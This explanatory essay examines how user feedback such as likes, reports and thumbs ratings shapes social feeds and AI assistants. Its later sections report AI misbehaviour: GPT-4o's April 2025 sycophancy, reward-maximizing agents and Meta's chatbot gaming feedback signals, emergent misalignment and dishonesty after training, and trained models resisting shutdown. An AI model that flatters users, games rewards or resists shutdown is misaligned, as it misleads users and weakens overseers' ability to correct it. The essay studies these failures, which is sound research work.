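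Few users will learn even this much by reading the code, and people who summarize it often make mistakes. Social Media Today (2023) repeated a popular summary that gave likes a boost of "30x" and replies "1x". In the formula that Twitter published, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. On the day of the August 2026 release, Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* warned that "One report can destroy your entire post." Others divided the weight of a report, 234, by the weight of a like, 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. Both claims apply the weights to actions people have already taken, but the formula applies them to the predicted chance of each action. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is normally tiny and needs a large weight to have any influence. The misunderstanding spread so widely that the code now contains a long comment correcting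 it.

### Would predictable weights help the wrong people?

Facebook often defended its secrecy by saying it didn't want to give people with bad intentions a playbook. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe the general problem in *The algorithm game*. An algorithm can't directly measure what its owner cares about, such as whether a borrower is reliable, so it relies on proxies. People learn the proxies and change their behaviour to get better treatment, the owner corrects the algorithm, and people adapt again. Bambauer and Zarsky don't think all of this gaming is harmful, and they find that the law's ways of encouraging or discouraging it have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. Still, their account suggests why a company might hesitate to publish its weights. If people know that a reply counts as much as ten likes, some will write posts just to get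 replies.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments use this argument far too freely. They say people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even when its owner discloses a great deal. The risk depends on how closely the algorithm's proxy is tied to what it should measure, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to bad decisions. A lender who counts on-time payments risks little by disclosing this, because the way to game that measure is to pay on time.

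Social media feeds do badly on all three counts. Replies are a poor proxy for what people value, as the study of 715 users found. Anyone can write a post that provokes replies, and such posts make the feed worse. Feeds therefore seem to be among the narrow range of cases where Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming is possible, so their argument doesn't answer the objection here.

A better reply is that secrecy doesn't stop professionals, who can learn the weights by testing. Facebook's history strongly supports this. In 2018 it reorganized its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, and measured its success with a points system in which a like earned 1 point, a reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. It didn't publish these numbers. Yet by April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80%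 negative because of the change, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In the autumn of 2018, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed had complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, based on his company's traffic and other publishers' results.

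These organizations published constantly and could see how each post performed, so secrecy about the rules hardly hindered the parties. It did keep the rules from a person who pressed "angry", who got no figures and had no reason to suspect there was anything to find out.

X's release of its ranking code is a test of what happens when a company does publish. Marketers responded quickly. Fifteen days after the August release, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* how "reply loops" and link penalties affect their promotion, and Social Media Today reported that getting someone to copy a post's link was worth 40 times as much as a like. X then made the kind of countermove that Bambauer and Zarsky describe. On November 19 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by early December its system was checking the 200 leading candidate posts for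 these labels each time it built a feed. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post labelled as reply bait. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

This sequence fits the gaming objection, but it doesn't show that publication made X worse. People were posting reply bait long before August, and Facebook had the same trouble with one-character comments while its weights were secret. Nobody appears to have measured reply bait on X before and after the release. X evidently didn't consider publishing a mistake, since it kept releasing new weights and publicly described its countermeasure. Narayanan argued in 2023 that platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it, and X seems to be trying this.

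Disclosure is useful beyond marketing because it lets outsiders investigate a platform. Amnesty International (2025) used X's public code to assess the platform's part in the 2024 riots in Britain, which followed false claims about an attacker. It could not have done the same with Facebook's ranking code, which is not public.

But the reply about professionals also creates a problem for X, because if secrecy favours people with the time and data to run tests, so does publishing 300,000 lines of code. Mick reads every version with Claude's help and advises people who want a larger audience. Someone who opens X for ten minutes won't read the code and will keep replying to posts they hate.

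The gaming objection is also about posters, not that person. A poster who fishes for replies makes replies a worse measure of what people want. A viewer who learns that angry replies bring more of the same, and presses "not interested" instead, makes X's information about them more accurate. Viewers could abuse the knowledge by organizing mass reports against someone, but X's formula doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each report. Reports might still affect a post through moderation or later training. X could also inform viewers without helping posters game the ranking. EU law already requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, and X could go further by putting a line beside the reply box that says replying may bring more posts like this one, which people who write ragebait already know.

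## What people believe their feedback does, and how they act on it

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 of them (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook chose which posts to show in their feed. These users thought the feed contained everything their friends posted, and if they missed something, they assumed that they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

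The researchers built a tool that showed participants all their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had displayed. Some participants discovered they had misjudged their friends. Seven had thought certain people simply didn't post, and one had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't very close.

Most of the 15 people who already knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that their friends must post more than any feed could hold. All 15 had used at least one of Facebook's feed settings, but the study doesn't show whether people learned about the filter from the settings or looked for the settings because they already knew about it. The number of years people had been members made no noticeable difference to whether they knew.

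People who know about a filter start to form theories of how it works. A related paper, *First I 'like' it, then I hide it* (Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), describes ten folk theories of Facebook's feed, drawn from interviews with 40 users. People also act on their theories. Two to six months after the 2015 study, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends. One had become "more selective about clicking 'like'" because of the effect on later posts, while a few others liked more posts than before to keep certain friends in their feeds. Facebook received the same click from all of them, even though a like now meant more than before from the first person and less from the others.

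Awareness has probably grown since then. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed people about TikTok, and nearly 60% said they deliberately curated their feeds. One respondent watched videos in the "correct" categories to the end, even the dull ones, and skipped the rest. Another would open a video on a neglected topic, leave, open it again and then search for the topic, without knowing whether any of this worked. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, so they may well think about algorithms more than most TikTok users do.

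### Different clicks on the same songs

Surveys record only what people say they do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested experimentally whether people's beliefs about a recommender change what they click.

They began with a definition. A naive user reacts to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses a way of behaving that maximizes the total enjoyment they expect from a whole series of songs:

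U(song 1, reaction 1) + U(song 2, reaction 2) + … + U(song T, reaction T)

Here U is the enjoyment a person gets from a song and their reaction to it, and T is the number of songs. Because early reactions affect which songs are recommended later, a strategic user may skip a song they like to avoid hearing twenty more like it. A naive user's behaviour doesn't depend on how they think the algorithm works or whether they expect later recommendations from it. The experiment varied both beliefs.

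The team recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. In two five-minute sessions, participants used a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. The player picked songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so nothing people did affected which songs it picked.

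At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they also divided the participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The third group received no such information.

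In the second session, people who had heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who had heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The group without information fell between them, about three songs from each. Listening times varied somewhat more in the listening-time group, as they would if people lingered on their favourites and left other songs quickly, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

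The promise of recommendations also changed participants' behaviour. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind. They also spent less time on each song, perhaps to give the algorithm more data.

Participants may only have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues' stronger evidence against this is that people who expected recommendations made more use of controls that the researchers had never mentioned to anyone. They also point out that the listening-time group gave fewer likes even though its instructions didn't mention likes. This is weaker evidence, because telling people that one signal matters more implies that the others matter less.

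One result fits less well with the theory that people adjust their clicks to get better recommendations. If the theory is right, information about how the algorithm learns should matter most to participants who will receive recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, and participants who had nothing to gain adjusted their clicks too. They may have been following habits from Spotify, or perhaps people try to make themselves understood by anything that is learning from them, whether or not they benefit.

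The team also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, its results varied widely over ten runs, and the question gave examples. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band. Another said they clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them.

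### Why someone might skip a video they enjoy

Haupt and colleagues use game theory to study what happens when many people behave strategically. In their model, the platform first sets a rule for turning viewing history into recommendations. New users then choose what to watch from a variety of content, a stage engineers call the cold start. Finally, the platform applies its rule. Users care about both what they watch during the cold start and what they get afterwards. The platform has the same goals as its users, but in one version of the model it assumes that they simply watch what they like.

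An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that out of every 100 users, 90 want football and 10 want birdwatching. Dog videos appeal to 90% of the football fans and 50% of the birdwatchers, while bird videos appeal to 10% of the football fans and 80% of the birdwatchers. A new user watches one of each. The platform would expect 8.1 football fans (90 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 4 birdwatchers (10 × 0.5 × 0.8) to do the same, so it estimates a 33% chance that the user is a birdwatcher and recommends football. If the user had watched only the bird video, the expected numbers would have been 0.9 and 4, and the estimate 82%.

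A birdwatcher who loves dogs is therefore better off skipping content about dogs. In the model, users with minority tastes may avoid popular content they like, and they watch content typical of their group even when they don't care for the particular item. A platform that assumed users skip only what they dislike would conclude that birdwatchers dislike dogs.

Haupt and colleagues also find that strategic users can harm others in their own group. In the example, this could happen if the platform updated its estimates after most birdwatchers had begun to skip dog videos. If only 10% of birdwatchers still watched them, a birdwatcher who honestly watched both videos would look even more like a football fan, and the platform's estimate would fall from 33% to 9%.

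Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) describe the underlying mistake more generally in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. A strategic user's reaction depends on both the recommendation and the algorithm that produced it, but developers usually assume it depends only on the recommendation.

### Treats for a dog on a path

People can also teach a system the wrong lesson without acting strategically, by giving feedback as they would to another person. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two ways of learning from a reward. One kind of learner treats the reward as a message, roughly "that was right", and tries to infer what the teacher wants. The other tries to collect as much reward as possible.

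Suppose a dog has to take four steps along a path to get into the house. Its owner gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house and does nothing when it steps back. A dog that treats the biscuits as messages about where to go soon learns the route, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible learns to step back so that it can earn another by stepping forward again. If it has ten steps, it can step back three times on the way and collect seven biscuits instead of four. With no limit on steps, it would never go in. The owner could prevent this by giving biscuits only at the door, or by scolding the dog for each step back severely enough to cancel out the next biscuit.

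In the first experiment, 39 people judged individual steps taken by cartoon dogs on a nine-tile grid, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six gave feedback that a dog seeking rewards could have exploited by going in circles. Some rewarded only steps in the right direction. Others rewarded any step onto the path, so a dog could have earned treats just by walking back and forth.

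The researchers then checked whether people would correct the problem once they saw it. They had 180 people each train one virtual dog, which learned from the feedback as they gave it. Some dogs ran on algorithms that interpreted feedback as messages, and people taught these dogs the whole task. The others ran on algorithms that maximized reward. People taught them to stay on the path but couldn't reliably get them into the house, because the dogs kept collecting rewards along the way. A simulated teacher that gave rewards mainly for reaching the house succeeded with every algorithm, but the human teachers didn't reduce the rewards that the dogs were exploiting.

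Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates disapproval.

Companies also run into this kind of failure, even though they train their products very differently from the way a dog on nine tiles is trained, and their engineers can look for it. When Meta optimized a chatbot too hard for heart reactions, it produced messages like "Bye! Sending Love!".

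### A slider that only shuffled the feed

People can also believe their feedback has an effect when it has none. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in their Twitter feed would be. One version only shuffled the posts, but it still raised satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider. When posts didn't fit the setting, people easily found explanations.

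*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect. In that study, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, or none. Average satisfaction differed between groups by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it, and those who did were slightly more satisfied, whether it worked or not.

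Hsu and colleagues, who include Vaccaro, suggest that the fake slider in the 2018 study may have pleased people because it was useful. The study showed ten posts at a time, so people had to move the slider to see any others. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also gives reason to doubt a large effect. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

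Even a small placebo effect is a problem for surveys that ask people whether they feel in control. In follow-up tests with Twitter users, people who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think that people who ignored the slider may have meant that they could change the feed, while people who used it may have meant that they had changed it. Neither answer shows that a control works. People can also underestimate controls. More than a third of the people in Mozilla's survey felt that YouTube's controls did nothing, although the experiment found that they had some effect.

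A better survey would ask people what they think a setting does, then compare their answers with what it does. Hsu and colleagues recommend that auditors do this. Researchers could also do it with the five questions used here, such as by asking people whom a button affects, and for how long, before they press it.

### False beliefs in the data

Wrong theories change the data that systems learn from, and the music-player experiment is the best evidence for this. Everyone heard songs from the same random pool, but people who believed that likes mattered rated 80% more songs than people who believed that listening time mattered. A company comparing the two groups might think that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

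Mistakes like this could also make A/B tests misleading. Cen and colleagues imagine a new recommender that receives more likes than the old one. The company would take this as approval, but users might enjoy its suggestions less and be clicking "like" more often to change what it shows them. Bucher (2016) saw people's ideas about Facebook's algorithm as helping in "moulding the Facebook algorithm itself".

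How much damage this does is unknown. Cen and colleagues didn't test whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations, and some of the distortions may cancel out, for example if one person gives fewer likes and another gives more. Strategic feedback can also help the person who gives it while making recommendations worse for others. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated might well have got more of the band's other music, as they wanted. But a system that pooled ratings would also have counted that thumbs-up in the song's favour when choosing music for strangers. Nearly all of this research concerns feeds and music, so beliefs about assistants, such as beliefs about what ChatGPT remembers, may have different effects.

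If companies told people how their feedback works, that would correct the mistaken theory of the Facebook user who pressed "angry" to see less of something, but it wouldn't help the birdwatcher. Users in Haupt and colleagues' model know the platform's rule exactly, and that is why they hide their love of dogs. Accurate knowledge can also distort the data if the rule penalizes people for watching what they like.

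Haupt and colleagues therefore propose changing the rule as well as explaining it. A platform could exclude videos that nearly everyone likes from its calculations, and tell users that it does. The birdwatcher could then watch dog videos without being sent football, and would have no reason to pretend. This depends on users believing the platform, and they may not if they have pressed "Not interested" and kept seeing the same videos.

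## ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs ratings probably helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, even if the people who gave them were only judging the answers in front of them. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised bad ideas, fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. For example, ChatGPT told someone who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the plan "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

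### Launch and rollback

The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would help GPT-4o make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In a detailed account published on May 2, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when it should correct them.

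OpenAI's tests before launch gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

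The main warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, apparently before the launch. In either version, OpenAI chose good test results over the unease of a few experts.

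The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

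The earlier version that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI said its responses were "more balanced", but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but did not link them to the April update, which was available for only a few days.

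It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more cautious in its May 2 account, saying that each of the changes "may have played a part" once combined, that user feedback had likely amplified the shift, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams had identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Training a version without the thumbs signal would help to settle the matter, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so in either account.

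OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even if the A/B test results were good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It admitted that it hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes from then on, with their known limitations. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't say how much a thumbs-up would count.

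### How flattery wins

OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights of its reward signals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a man shows ChatGPT a business plan during training, and the model writes two answers. The candid answer says that the plan doesn't explain who would buy the product. It scores 0.7 on the main reward signal and 0.6 on a signal that predicts thumbs ratings. The flattering answer calls the plan inspired, and scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs, the combined scores are

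candid answer = 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 0.7 − 0.1w

flattering answer = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The two answers tie when thumbs carry 40% of the weight. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes answers like it more likely. Raising the weight from 39% to 41% would barely change either score but would reverse their order. A real model learns from many prompts, each with its own threshold, so its character would probably shift more gradually.

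A flattering answer can also win without anyone raising the weight on thumbs. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and thumbs have 30%, the candid answer wins by 0.67 to 0.62. Suppose the company then adds a third signal, for up-to-date information, and takes its 30% from the main signal. Both answers are equally up to date, so the new signal favours neither. But the main signal now has only 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer leads by 0.47 to 0.46 on the two original signals. OpenAI may have meant something like this when it said that changes which looked good separately had together weakened its primary signal.

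No rater asked for that result. If 0.6 and 0.9 are the shares of raters who would press thumbs-up, most would have approved of the candid answer too. Those who approved of the flattering answer were saying that they liked it, not that ChatGPT should encourage a stranger's dangerous plan. One rating among millions normally has very little influence, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user's ratings can shift a small open model's answers for everyone.

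Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the nearest real counterpart to the example. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, whereas the example adds up scores for the same answer, but they faced a similar trade-off. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell further when hearts had a weight of 0.3 than when they had 0.1. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because people seldom send a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the model's training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

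Someone who pressed thumbs-up in early 2025 might have guessed that a rating could affect other people, but not that ratings would help make ChatGPT more flattering for 500 million weekly users. Users couldn't know how much their ratings would count or which update would use them, and only OpenAI could undo the change.

### Better work, lower ratings

The example assumes that people rate a flattering answer higher than a more accurate one. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested something close to this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of an assistant running on the same OpenAI model. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version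 was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

About 400 people then each used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get comments on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one without instructions, which was already quite agreeable. This suggests that candour lowers ratings more than extra flattery raises them. The policy questions had no correct answers, so these people weren't necessarily rejecting the truth, and some may have disliked being contradicted. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

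ChatGPT's users reacted in much the same way when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. Some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

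People may also give lower ratings to an assistant that improves their work. Researchers at Microsoft found this in an experiment with 297 American workers (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*). Each participant wrote two briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work at a client company. For the first brief, the researchers gave 153 randomly chosen participants a planning aid. After a participant typed a request, the aid asked about the brief's message, its readers and what they should take from it. It then offered choices about analysis, structure and points to consider, and the assistant used the participant's selections in its draft. The other 144 participants used the same assistant without the aid. Nobody had the aid for the second brief.

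A language model graded the briefs from 1 to 4, after the researchers had removed the formatting so that neat headings wouldn't affect the scores. Briefs written with the aid scored 0.09 points higher on average, a small but statistically significant difference. People who graded a sample of the briefs found a larger advantage, 0.44 points, but their copies still had the formatting. The participants who had used the aid also did better on the second brief, which they wrote without it, and gave the assistant clearer instructions.

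Yet they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the other group did, and felt 0.25 points less in control. They also found the first brief more mentally demanding, and it took them about 28 minutes, compared with 16 for the other group.

Someone who spends an extra 11 minutes on a slightly better brief may reasonably rate the tool as less helpful, especially since they never see the brief they would have written without it. But if a company kept whichever version got the higher ratings, it would drop the planning aid, and its customers would write worse briefs without knowing why.

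Other ratings may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Random ratings like these mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but collecting more ratings would make the signal in favour of flattery clearer, because millions of people share a liking for praise.

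### What developers can read in the ratings

A company can predict fairly well how people will rate a new model. Han and colleagues had their heart-predicting model score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. Meta could use the scores to predict how many hearts a model would get, but not how a model would behave if trained to earn them, for example that it would add the affectionate sign-offs described earlier.

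To foresee that, developers need to know what people are rewarding. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find out before training. Software searches pairs of answers that people have compared for features that often distinguish one answer from the other, such as emojis or a refusal. A language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

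They applied this to seven datasets and found that people's preferences differed between them. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often in favour of toxic answers. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, annotators preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, which annotators elsewhere marked down. A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, may be training a model on contradictory judgements.

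Developers can also act on what they find with this method. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% without reducing its overall performance. But the features they found captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model learns from the same data. The method also compares pairs of answers, while a thumbs rating concerns only one, and it would miss any preference that people could not express by choosing between the answers they were shown. Still, if ChatGPT's users gave more thumbs-up to answers that praised them, a similar analysis could probably have revealed this before the April update.

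### Training effects that spread

Even a developer who knows exactly what a reward favours may not foresee where the model will show the behaviour it learns. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, including a playful one called Nerdy, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

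The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Some of those answers then became training data for later models, which strengthened the habit. As a result, people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality also saw goblins in their answers. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. By the time it found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than the previous model.

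Unlike the goblins, some habits that spread are harmful. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. None of the model's test answers were misaligned before it was trained on risky financial advice, and 40.7% were afterwards.

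*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that emergent misalignment has also followed training with rewards that had no harmful content. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how material meant to teach business skills made a released model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations to see whether it would carry over to other situations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations. Spreading isn't always a fault, then, but it is hard to know in advance what will spread.

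### Forecasts before training

One promising way to predict the effects of training is to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. Runjin Chen and colleagues used these in 2025 to define persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy. They have a model answer questions first under instructions to be sycophantic and then under instructions not to be, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations. They can then measure how much more strongly a set of training answers points in that direction than the model's own answers do. The larger this difference, the more sycophantic the model tends to become after training on that set. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before narrow training help to predict which questions it will answer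 badly afterwards.

Just reading the data works less well. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that neither people nor leading AI models could reliably spot the relevant signals in training data. Ye and colleagues tested this with machine learning researchers, using an automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model in some unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

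Ye and colleagues then showed the researchers some of the datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produced several of the behaviours. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. The datasets came from a search for ones that would surprise people, so researchers would probably do better with ordinary training data.

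The same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance on a different test. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked it whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy. It was right 48.8% of the time on a set of questions where the answer was yes half the time. In the test by Ye and colleagues, the model could assume that each dataset would cause at least one of the eight behaviours and only had to choose among them. Here it had to judge whether a fault would increase at all, which is closer to what a company needs to know before it trains on a new batch of ratings.

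Chen, Lee and colleagues then built a forecasting system that was right 69.7% of the time. One AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes towards the fault in question and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the fault has appeared in other models and how prone the model already is to it. Most of the system's predictive accuracy came from the broad rating. Like Ye and colleagues, they studied models that learn by imitating example answers, so the result may not hold for models trained on a reward signal, as OpenAI did with the thumbs ratings.

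Forecasting may also have a natural limit, since some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues built didn't produce the same effect when they trained a model on them a second time. Companies therefore still need to test models after training, though those tests can also miss problems. *Knowingly Wrong* describes models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. Mixing in other data, or training the model further on harmless data, can hide the problem from general tests without removing it.

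A company that can't forecast how a million ratings will change its model can't tell users what their ratings will do. But it can find out what those ratings tend to reward, and it could tell users that. For example, it could explain that people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, which users could understand and keep in mind before rating an answer.

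## What assistants tell people about thumbs, regenerate and reports

Most AI products don't tell people what will happen to a rating or what ratings tend to reward. Frik and colleagues found that in most of the products they examined, nothing on the screen showed whether a rating would help train the model for everyone or only adjust the answers of the person who gave it. Users also couldn't see who would read their feedback or what other data would be sent with it.

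eBay was a partner in this study, and two of the four researchers worked there. After inspecting the 40 products, the team recruited 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal experts. Each of them assessed the feedback tools of three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy a tool was to find and how clear its wording was. The 13 people who tried the prototype were all eBay customers. The staff may have judged by their own company's habits, and the inspected products were all free, popular and in English. The researchers were looking for common problems and did not try to measure how widespread each one is.

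### Votes sent before the explanation

The earlier disagreement about whether a thumb rates the text or the whole feature got worse when a feature produced several things at once. If an eBay assistant wrote advice and also recommended products, some people thought the thumb below rated only the products, some thought it rated both, and others thought it rated the whole feature. The eBay experts disagreed too.

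People could also send feedback before they meant to. Some of the experts were surprised that picking a reason from a list sent it immediately, with no chance to confirm. Products that explained how they used feedback usually did so in a form that opened after the person clicked the thumb, and in some cases the vote had already been sent. "Learn more" links mostly led to long general policies that rarely covered feedback.

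In many products, people could not edit or withdraw feedback they had sent by mistake. Sometimes clicking the thumb again emptied the icon, but nothing explained whether this deleted the rating. The prototype showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, but many participants didn't notice it until the researchers pointed it out.

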